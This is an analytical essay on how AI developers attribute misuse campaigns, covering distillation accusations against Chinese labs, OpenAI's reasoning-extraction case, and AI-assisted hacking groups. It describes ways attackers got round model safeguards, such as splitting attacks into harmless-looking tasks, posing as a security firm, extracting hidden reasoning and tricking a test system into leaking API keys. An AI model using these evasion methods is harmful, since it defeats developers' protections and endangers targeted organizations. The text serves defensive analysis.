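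Many ordinary customers try a new model on the day it comes out, so MiniMax's quick move to the new Claude model may look more suspicious than it is. To judge it, investigators would need to know what share of unrelated traffic moved in the same 24 hours. Researchers use a similar baseline to estimate how often social media accounts would act alike by chance. Anthropic surely had the figure for Claude but didn't publish it.

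#### Who was behind them?

Request metadata is information that comes with a prompt, such as details of the software that sent it. Anthropic didn't say which metadata led it to DeepSeek's researchers or Moonshot's senior staff. The metadata is probably better evidence than network addresses, which a proxy service can hide, but a user could fake some of it.

Even when metadata correctly identifies a user, it doesn't show what that person was told to do. AI developers employ many programmers, who have the same reasons to use Claude as other programmers. In a later advisory, US security agencies accused MiniMax of distillation and also said it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work. Some traffic from an AI developer's staff could therefore be ordinary work, though it still breaks the regional rules.

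The content of the prompts helps to rule out ordinary business use. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and another model could learn from those scores. Businesses that test chatbots also ask for grading, but the same accounts asked for replies that would avoid triggering Chinese political censorship, which such businesses have much less reason to request. Anthropic judged that the purpose was "likely" to train DeepSeek's own models, and no other explanation fits as well.

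The timing is the best evidence of purpose in MiniMax's case. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so investigators could see what the accounts were collecting and compare it with the model once it came out. A match found this way is harder to explain away than a resemblance noticed only after the release.

The partners' sightings could be the strongest evidence of who was behind the accounts, because they come from other companies' records. A partner that spotted the same group by itself would add an independent finding, but one that searched for technical traces sent by Anthropic may have repeated any mistake in them. Anthropic didn't name the partners or say which campaigns they had seen.

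#### How much does the case establish?

MiniMax accounted for roughly four fifths of the exchanges, Moonshot for a fifth, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges can still be useful for training if they were well chosen. But Anthropic also claimed that the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and DeepSeek's exchanges are too few to support that.

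Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion. It competes with all three companies, and it used the same announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it only described the kinds of evidence it had. It released no network addresses, account records or dates of activity, so outsiders could not examine the evidence itself.

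These interests don't make the accusation false, and OpenAI had already made a similar one in a February 12 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and TechInformed quotes OpenAI's complaint about "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding detection. TechInformed also dates OpenAI's concern to January 2025, when OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

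Just Security treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's findings. It does strengthen those findings, because OpenAI examined its own logs. But OpenAI was also a competitor seeking help from lawmakers, so the two companies shared a motive. The memo mentioned university research labs too, some of which may have been doing ordinary research.

Google did not name anyone behind the campaign it disclosed at about the same time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google had disrupted attacks, involving more than 100,000 prompts, on the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models. According to The Decoder, Google called the activity intellectual property theft and attributed it to companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge. The imaginary company with 500 employees would send 100,000 prompts in two weeks, so a campaign of this size could be the work of a rival, a startup or an academic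 group. Google was right not to name anyone if it lacked good evidence of who was responsible.

Distillation was also one of seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said that only one case in the report, a distillation case, involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Copying the best model requires using it, while an attacker can often break into a company with a cheaper one.

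### OpenAI's core group and the other users

OpenAI's case from the summer of 2026 was harder because it involved thousands of users who each did very little. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it had completely stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

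The users were trying to obtain protected reasoning, the normally hidden record of how OpenAI's model works through a task. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI, stresses that the users didn't break OpenAI's encryption or access stored conversations. It describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is more cautious than its title.

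OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson doesn't say how large the cluster was, so it could include nearly all of the 15,000 users or leave almost all of them unexplained.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) missed this distinction. It summarized the case as a coordinated campaign "attributed to Moonshot AI associates" and didn't mention a core. OpenAI is partly to blame, because it called all the activity a "campaign" but attributed only part of it to anyone.

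#### Could the other users have copied the method?

OpenAI found the users by looking for a pattern in their prompts, so the shared pattern shows only that they used the same method, not that they acted together. Their accounts could have belonged to the core group, customers of a reseller, people at a different AI company, or curious users who had learned the method from someone.

It matters whether the method was already public. OpenAI called it "novel". Outside researchers told the company about a similar weakness in August, after the campaign was over, so their report can't have given the users the idea. There is no known public description from July or earlier. It is therefore unlikely that thousands of people read about the method, and even less likely that they all discovered it separately within a month.

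The remaining possibilities are that one group controlled most of the accounts, or that the method spread in private, for example through a chat group or a seller's software. Either could have made the number of users nearly quadruple in about three days. Private sharing wouldn't require a common plan, just as passing around a working command for Tay didn't.

The low activity is just as ambiguous. The users sent an average of four prompts each over the two days, compared with more than 600 exchanges per account in Anthropic's case. An organizer might spread the work this thinly to avoid notice, but people trying out a copied trick would probably also send only a few prompts each.

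OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by comparing what the users asked. Someone collecting training data wants many different tasks, so they would probably divide a list of tasks among their accounts with little overlap. People who copied a trick would be more likely to repeat the example that came with it or ask about whatever interested them. The accounts' sign-up dates would also help. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls afterwards, possibly because new accounts were part of the problem.

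Separate findings for the core and the rest let OpenAI act on what it knows about each. It can ban everyone who used the method, since that broke its terms, and warn other developers about the weakness, which it says exists in their models too. It can do both without knowing who the users were. Accusing Moonshot requires that knowledge, so the accusation should cover only the accounts that the evidence connects to Moonshot.

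#### Is the attribution to Moonshot convincing?

Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution in OpenAI's announcement. The company told CyberScoop, which published the article, that it was sharing nothing more "for security reasons". Security is a fair reason to withhold some details, because operators who learn how they were detected will change their methods. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't give the size of the core or describe the evidence in general terms, as Anthropic had done in February.

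OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since Moonshot's Kimi models offer customers a free or cheap alternative to its own. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, and its article contains no reply. Moonshot's involvement is plausible, mainly because Anthropic had reported months earlier that the company was trying to extract Claude's reasoning. But that accusation also makes Moonshot an obvious suspect, and investigators may accept weaker evidence against a company they already suspect.

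The small number of prompts is weak evidence against a copying attempt in this case. For a paper it published in November, OpenAI trained one copy of a model on full reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copy trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to iFeng's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each example of protected reasoning is therefore more useful for training than an ordinary answer. The July users may also have been testing the method before using it on a larger scale.

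### What did the US government add?

The US government made the same accusation in 2026. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models. On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

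The agencies went further than the developers. They described distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy, dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024, and listed which American models each company had used. For example, they said Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. This may be the one distillation case in Anthropic's September report that involved its most capable models. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

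The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot give detailed conclusions but not the evidence behind them, and some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. This can't be right as written, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and more than six months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have merged several periods into one list.

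The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to collect its outputs. The agencies also mention that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Sharing may break the terms of service, but software companies also do it just to save money.

These problems don't refute the main accusation. The agencies may have intelligence that no AI company has, such as intercepted messages or an informant's account, which could show what a company did with the answers. But they may have relied largely on what the American developers told them. In that case, the advisory would repeat the developers' findings with a government's authority, but it wouldn't be a separate source because both would rest on the same logs.

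China has rejected the charges, but a general denial is about as hard to check as an accusation without published evidence. The accused companies could do more to settle the matter, because they have the data they trained their models on and the American developers don't.

The agencies advised developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription price would suggest, new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs are more useful than a count of prompts, but they would also flag a programmer who leaves a coding agent running all night.

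They also recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This is riskier than a ban when the suspicion is wrong. A banned customer knows something has happened and can complain, but a benchmark tester who receives altered answers may unknowingly publish false scores.

### Banning a network, closing a gap or punishing a company

OpenAI described its wider response on November 20, 2026. According to iFeng, OpenAI found that distillers often spread their requests over very large groups of accounts. When it identifies such a group, it bans all of its accounts. It has removed thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week, with a marked rise in the summer. OpenAI aims to make distillers pay more and wait longer for less data.

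At that scale, even a low error rate affects many people. If OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts in a week and 1% of the bans were mistaken, 200 innocent customers would lose their accounts. The proxy networks make such mistakes more likely because they carry unrelated customers' requests alongside the distiller's. Some of those customers may not know that the cheap access they bought came from a fraudulent account.

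OpenAI can avoid part of this problem by making its models harder to copy. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, attempts to extract protected reasoning in the company's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The protection works equally well against a rival company, a reseller's customer and a curious student, so OpenAI doesn't need to know which of them it is facing. It doesn't stop people from collecting ordinary answers.

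Punishing a distiller requires more evidence. The legal research institute LawAI explains that a model's ordinary outputs are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. In its view, the strongest argument for calling mass distillation theft is that distillers make unusual efforts, such as coordinating proxy accounts, to learn more than a normal customer could. Proof of coordination could therefore matter in court as well as in an investigation. LawAI adds that the legal position would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, which the users in OpenAI's July case were trying to get.

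In April, the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that would require the government to identify and punish adversarial distillation, according to CNAS (2026), a national security think tank. The bill is aimed at foreign "entities of concern". A developer can ban a network without knowing who runs it, but to penalize a company under such a law, the government would have to show which company was responsible.

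## How do developers decide who was behind a campaign, and how sure they are?

A developer can show that 50 accounts belong together without knowing who runs them. To name somebody, investigators have to link the accounts to a person, the person to an organization, and often the organization to a sponsor, such as a government. Each step needs new evidence and can fail in a different way.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it can be wrong |
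|---|---|---|
| These accounts form one cluster | Shared traits that unrelated accounts would rarely have | The accounts only share a reseller |
| This person ran them | A reused online handle, or personal details in the prompts | Somebody else was using the person's account |
| The person worked for this organization | Contracts, work reports, payments | The person was acting privately |
| This government was behind the organization | Orders, funding, information from an insider | The organization acted on its own, hoping to please the government |

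Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, similarly distinguishes between the machine an attack came from, the person who operated it and the party ultimately responsible.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the work into questions about how the attack worked, what kind of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. They argue that uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. An engineer can often tell from the traces on a computer how an intruder got in, but a motive leaves no such trace, so analysts have to propose explanations and test them. Even with a record of every command an operator typed, a developer may not know whether the operator was working for someone else.

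Outside sources can supply information that the logs lack. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to prepare propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic's investigators concluded that this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, the influence branch of the Russian mercenary organization Wagner. The investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that also confirmed the identities of the people involved. The link between Politology and the Russian state depends on a separate assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023, which one user's conversations with Claude could hardly have established.

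### Why Facebook wouldn't name its suspect

On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior. The obvious suspect was the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that Facebook had blamed for much of the abuse around the 2016 US election. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, explained why the company wouldn't name the IRA this time (Facebook, 2018).

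Stamos discussed four kinds of evidence, starting with political motive and contact with known actors. Facebook declined to judge political motive in public because it had no spies or intercepted messages to judge it by. The evidence of contact was that an IRA account had administered one of the group's Pages, but genuine political groups had also dealt with IRA material. Stamos said that sharing a secret, such as unpublished stolen data, is much stronger evidence than open contact.

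The group's methods also resembled the IRA's, but Facebook and others had described those methods publicly, so anybody could have copied them. The technical traces weren't good enough for high confidence, and Facebook passed them to law enforcement agencies, which had more information.

Even when Facebook was sure who had run a campaign, it could be less sure about the sponsor. Stamos used a ten-step scale by the researcher Jason Healey, which starts with attacks that a government tries to stop and ends with attacks by people who are fully part of the government. Facebook put the theft of emails during the 2016 campaign at the top of the scale because it had tied the thieves to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It had high confidence that the IRA ran the other main campaign that year, but the IRA's relationship with the Russian government was still disputed. Stamos thought most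 people placed it between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered".

Banning accounts protects people immediately, but it may also cut off the evidence that would have identified the operators. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, explained that the company prefers to keep watching a campaign while there is more to learn, but that it removed the 32 Pages and accounts sooner because an event was approaching.

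Influence operations are also hard to trace because their operators use the platform as its designers intended. These operations therefore lack many of the technical signs of a break-in, as Stamos pointed out in First Draft's *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*. Somebody who asks a chatbot to write 20 short comments about tariffs is also using it as intended.

### Scoring evidence and testing rival explanations

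Investigators who already suspect someone can easily collect clues that fit and ignore the rest. Hilt, in *Threat Attribution Framework*, describes how TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, tries to prevent this:

1. Analysts give each piece of evidence a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly it points to the actor.
2. They sort the evidence under four headings: the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims.
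3. They build the strongest rival explanation they can and look for evidence that would rule it out. If they can't rule it out, their confidence doesn't go up.
4. In the meantime, they track the activity under a temporary label such as SHADOW-EARTH-007. "Earth" means that the motive looks like espionage, and 007 is only a serial number.
5. A review board decides whether the case is good enough for a permanent name.

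A single internet address gets a poor score, D4, because unrelated people often use the same address at different times. A malware loader that the group wrote for its own use gets A2. Analysts don't change these scores during a case, so they can't raise a clue's score to suit their theory.

The third step matters most. Qintel's *From Chatter to Chain of Custody* recommends treating a known group, a copycat and a false flag (clues planted to incriminate somebody else) as real possibilities, and scoring the evidence that counts against each one. Most clues fit several explanations. For example, an investigator would expect prompts in Russian from a Russian agency, a Russian criminal or a Russian speaker in another country, so the language doesn't help to choose among the three.

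AI may already have made some of the scores outdated. A custom loader gets A2 partly because it takes effort to develop and groups tend to reuse their loaders. But Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. Scores such as D4 and B2 also look like measurements, although they are someone's judgments. Rid and Buchanan had warned that the mathematical formalism in the Diamond Model, from which TrendAI takes its four headings, may suggest more precision than the model has.

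The method is also slow. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) estimates that one well-supported attribution takes an analyst several weeks. A developer that bans thousands of accounts can't do this for all of them.

### Planted clues and the Winter Olympics

Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, is the standard example of a false flag. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and the file's record of the tools used to build it exactly matched earlier Lazarus malware.

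Researchers at the security company Kaspersky compared this record with the rest of the program and found that it listed older tools than the ones that had built the code, so somebody had copied it from a Lazarus file. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU over the attack.

A forged clue can match a known group's malware exactly, and this one would have continued to look like excellent evidence if nobody had looked for something that contradicted it. Kaspersky's discovery of the forgery removed a major reason to blame North Korea but didn't reveal who the forger was, so the case against the Russian officers needed other evidence.

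The clues in an AI developer's logs are often easy to fake. An operator who wants to seem to be in China can have one model translate every prompt into Chinese before sending it to another, or run a script only during Beijing office hours. It is harder to fake months of consistent behavior, or knowledge that only one group could have.

### What does "high confidence" mean?

US intelligence agencies' current rules for expressing doubt are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as *ICD 203*. It gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and assigns each term a range of probabilities.

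| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are, so an analyst can have high confidence that something has only an even chance of happening. To avoid confusion, the directive doesn't allow a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. It also requires analysts to explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, what new information would make them more or less so.

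These rules followed some serious mistakes. National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which preceded the Iraq War, among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Since 2007, the directive has required analysts to state both their level of confidence and the basis for it.

The intelligence community's *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018) applies three levels of confidence to judgments about who was behind a hack. High confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and there is no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half the evidence points one way, but there are serious gaps.

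AI companies don't have to follow any of this. Unless a company explains what it means by "high confidence", readers can't tell whether it means beyond reasonable doubt or just that the investigators felt sure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave reasons for its high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. They included the code's textbook style, its many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These details let readers judge the conclusion for themselves. Google was more guarded about identity, and wrote of a "suspected PRC-nexus" actor, meaning one that probably had some link to China.

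### Does a skilled attack still point to a government?

Anthropic gives the actors it tracks labels such as GTG-20006, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". A label lets investigators discuss a group before they know who is in it. However, the first digit may indicate the actor's origin or type. In the report's cyber cases, it is 1 for the Chinese group, 2 for the Russian espionage group, and 5 for the criminals and the hacktivist. If so, the label already includes part of the attribution, and changing it later would mean admitting a mistake.

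The Anthropic report's most important claim about attribution is that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that for decades investigators took skilled operations as a sign of a government and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic argues that AI now does the work that used to need a well-funded team, such as searching for weak points, building tools and sorting stolen data. People can also download ready-made frameworks that organize AI agents for an attack. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) similarly argues that attackers who use AI agents may come to resemble each other so much that their techniques no longer identify them.

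Anthropic's cases show that one person or a loose criminal group can now run operations skilled enough to have once suggested a state, so skill alone can't prove that a state was involved. The cases don't show how often skilled operations belong to states, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they aren't typical. If most of the skilled campaigns a developer finds still turn out to be government work, skill is still a useful clue that a state was involved.

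*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a larger Anthropic study, also doesn't show whether technical skill separates governments from criminals, because it didn't test this. It examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored how dangerous each actor's use of AI was. An actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of that score, so it accounted for about 8% of their variation.

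Anthropic says that state and criminal actors now differ mainly in what they intend. That may be true, but it is a problem for investigators because, according to Rid and Buchanan, technical evidence is especially poor at showing intent.

### A hacktivist, a criminal network and two students

GTG-50029 was a single French speaker who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the actor had got into at least 14. The actor also built a search engine, with tens of millions of rows of data, that could look up a political movement's affiliates by name. A few years ago, investigators could reasonably have guessed that a team was responsible. Anthropic had better evidence than an outsider would, because it could see one actor both building and using the tools. It published no name, but the choice of targets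 supports calling the actor a hacktivist even without one.

Anthropic treated several clusters as one operation in the case of GTG-50014. It suspected that the people behind them were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. The affiliates seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their "approaches and objectives" that they belonged together.

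Similar methods are weaker evidence of a link than they look. Anthropic's own report says that the hacktivist, these criminals and the Russian espionage group "all showed similar methodology", although nobody thinks they were working together. Most criminals in this business also steal login details, copy databases and demand money. By Stamos's standard, a shared secret would be much better evidence, such as two affiliates using the same stolen key before either had sold it. Anthropic may well have found something like that. It published the identifiers of Telegram groups and the locations where the thieves stored stolen data, but the reason it gives for joining the clusters is their similarity.

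GTG-10007 is the hardest of the three to classify. It was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organizations, including foreign governments, and had AI agents searching for software flaws around the clock. Anthropic calls this a "sustained espionage operation" but doesn't name a sponsor.

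Here is how three explanations compare when an analyst sets them against the published evidence.

| Evidence | Working for the state | Selling to private buyers | Practicing for a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software collected military doctrine and defense news, and wrote it up like intelligence reports | Fits well | Fits if a buyer wanted it | Hard to explain |
| The operators' hands-on break-ins were all at victims inside China | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
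| The group kept a private stock of working attack code | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A student was looking for an offensive hacking job | Fits if the state work was part-time | Fits | Fits well |

The stock of attack code is the most alarming item but the least useful, because it is consistent with every explanation. The first two rows support conflicting explanations. A mixture might account for both, for instance if the students did paid work for a contractor and practiced on local companies in between. The group's software delivered its summaries to an online portal, so a list of the people who logged in to read them would probably help identify who was behind the campaign more than further malware analysis would.

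Anthropic was right not to name a sponsor. Its word "espionage" goes slightly further than its published evidence, because the word suggests a customer who wanted the secrets. CyberScoop simplified when it described an exploit foundry "run by Chinese undergraduates". Anthropic had identified two of the operators as students, and the others may have been in charge.

### How a stolen key incriminates its owner

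The hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign on other people's API keys. A key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request so that the developer knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies it can use the model as that customer. The logs then connect the attack to an uninvolved company with a real address and a valid payment card.

Anthropic says a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, free computing, and "cover", because the activity appears to belong to the key's owner. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys customers had left in them by mistake, and tested which ones worked. The hacktivist then sent requests through a relay that switched between keys, so the requests blended in with each owner's normal traffic.

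Using other customers' accounts hides how many attackers there are as well as who they are. One person appears in the records as several unrelated businesses, none of which did very much. Investigators can't connect these accounts by payment details or sign-up dates, because the accounts belong to different customers. They have to compare the suspicious requests instead, which share the attacker's habits.

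Investigators may be able to clear an API key's owner by looking for two different kinds of work under that key. Suppose a company's software sends Claude invoices in German every weekday, and one night someone uses the same key to ask in French about weaknesses in a political party's website. If the invoices continue as usual, theft is more likely than a sudden change of business. Investigators can also check whether the key was publicly visible before the strange requests began. They shouldn't assume theft, though, because a guilty customer has a reason to claim that the key was stolen.

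Developers can't identify an attacker from a key's owner alone, because the key may be stolen. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing the company's keys, then automatically switched to those keys and kept attacking the company. A developer that looked only at who owned the keys would have blamed the victim. A follow-on campaign attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

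Some stolen keys end up with resellers, so one key may be linked to a thief, a reseller, several paying users and a victim.

### GTG-1002 and the Chinese state

Anthropic made its best-known attribution in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025. The report described hackers who had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It assessed "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

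In the full report published with the announcement, Anthropic dropped the grade and called the group Chinese and state-sponsored. Nearly all of the report's 13 pages are about how the attack worked, which covers Rid and Buchanan's questions of "how" and "what". Anthropic addressed their question of "who" in one sentence.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that "there's nothing in the report" from Anthropic that is useful as intelligence, because it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces other companies use to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Such checks can also support or undermine an attribution. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media added that Anthropic hadn't explained its attribution method and that no government agency had publicly confirmed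 the result. China denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a reporter some of the missing reasons. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that he cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from 9 to 6, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had more evidence that it couldn't disclose, and had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs.

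These reasons vary widely in strength. Office hours suggest that the hackers had jobs, but those could be at a private company, and several other countries share China's time zone. The holiday is better evidence of a link to China, but it isn't evidence of state involvement. Relying on the choice of targets requires the sort of political inference that Facebook had thought a company shouldn't make in public. The attribution therefore depends on the overlaps with earlier groups. An overlap in infrastructure could be very strong evidence if it was a server that only one group had ever used, or nearly worthless if it was a rented relay. The hackers' tools can't have helped much, because according to the report they were mostly ordinary open-source programs.

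The published evidence makes a link to China likely and state sponsorship plausible. "High confidence" in sponsorship requires the evidence that Anthropic withheld, and readers have to trust that it exists and is good.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted the attribution but questioned the motive. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. But the hackers took some trouble to hide what they were doing. They split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security company, so they may just have wanted a good coding tool.

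Anthropic's announcement originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three per second, 3,000 requests would take about 17 minutes rather than one second, so the first version overstated the speed by hundreds of times. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, which supports the claim that software was running the attack. The rate is not evidence of who the hackers were, but an error that large in the headline description of the attack is a reason to want evidence for the claims that are harder to check.

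By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That sounds weaker than high confidence, and the passage doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may have become less sure, or it may have adopted a more careful house style, since elsewhere in the report it uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general. With a fixed scale, readers wouldn't have to guess. The newer report partly addresses Beaumont's complaint by including indicators of compromise for several cases.

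### The think tank with an address in Israel

In August 2026, OpenAI was more careful about the limits of what it knew. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a street address in Israel. The institute's website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

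OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". On the intelligence agencies' scale, that would mean a probability of 80 to 95%, although OpenAI doesn't say it uses that scale. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, told ChatGPT to remove any signs of this from its English, and connected through services that hide a user's location.

Another clue came from an article on the website that called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so the text was probably a machine translation. But this is evidence about the website's author, and OpenAI's models hadn't written the site's articles. It also suggests a family of languages rather than a country. The Russian prompts don't identify a country either, since many people in Israel also speak Russian. OpenAI presumably had location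 data to support its "very likely", but it didn't publish any.

Online traces suggested that a handful of real people in Israel might have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. They could have been organizers, paid helpers or academics who believed the institute was genuine. OpenAI wrote that it was "not in a position to determine" how they were connected to the institute or to the operators in Russia. It didn't name them or any Russian organization or sponsor.

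## When did the first explanation turn out to be wrong or incomplete?

When a system fails in public, the organization running it often names a cause within a day or two, before its staff have finished checking the logs. Four cases from 2017 to 2025 show how these early judgments can go wrong. The oldest did not involve AI, but it is the best documented because an independent official questioned the staff and published the findings.

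### The television audience that looked like an attack

On May 7, 2017, the comedian John Oliver urged viewers of the HBO program *Last Week Tonight* to send the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The FCC's comment website soon became slow or unavailable. In a statement the next day, the FCC blamed "multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks", in which somebody uses many machines to flood a site with traffic. Its chief information officer, David Bray, said the agency's analysis had revealed "deliberate attempts by external actors".

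In an email that day, quoted by Federal Times (2018), Bray claimed to be 99.9% confident and suggested that Oliver had stirred up trolls from 4chan. The evidence was that many requests hadn't led to a comment and that the suspected bots came from cloud providers. Bray also argued that normal people couldn't keep filing comments in less than a millisecond.

A crowd can produce much the same traffic. If 60,000 viewers each open a page once in the same minute, the requests arrive a millisecond apart on average. Anyone who reloads a slow page and then gives up adds several requests but no comment. Traffic from cloud providers is a better reason to suspect software, but it doesn't show that anyone meant harm.

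The FCC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, rejected the claim in August 2018. The investigators had expected to review Bray's analysis, but found that nobody had done one and that the logs were "not readily available". The traffic spikes coincided with the broadcast and later social media posts of the program's links. Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks*, a summary of the findings, dates the first surge to within 30 minutes of the segment. The inspector general concluded that the surge, combined with flaws in the system's design, had probably caused the disruption. The federal audit office, GAO, also attributes the disruption to a surge in comments.

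People inside the FCC could have prevented the mistake. Managers knew the show might cover net neutrality but didn't warn the computer staff. After it aired, officials suggested to Bray that public interest in the show had caused the trouble, but he treated the show as the trigger for an attack. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*, an adviser, Tony Summerlin, argued at length with Bray over the phrase "deliberate attempts by external actors".

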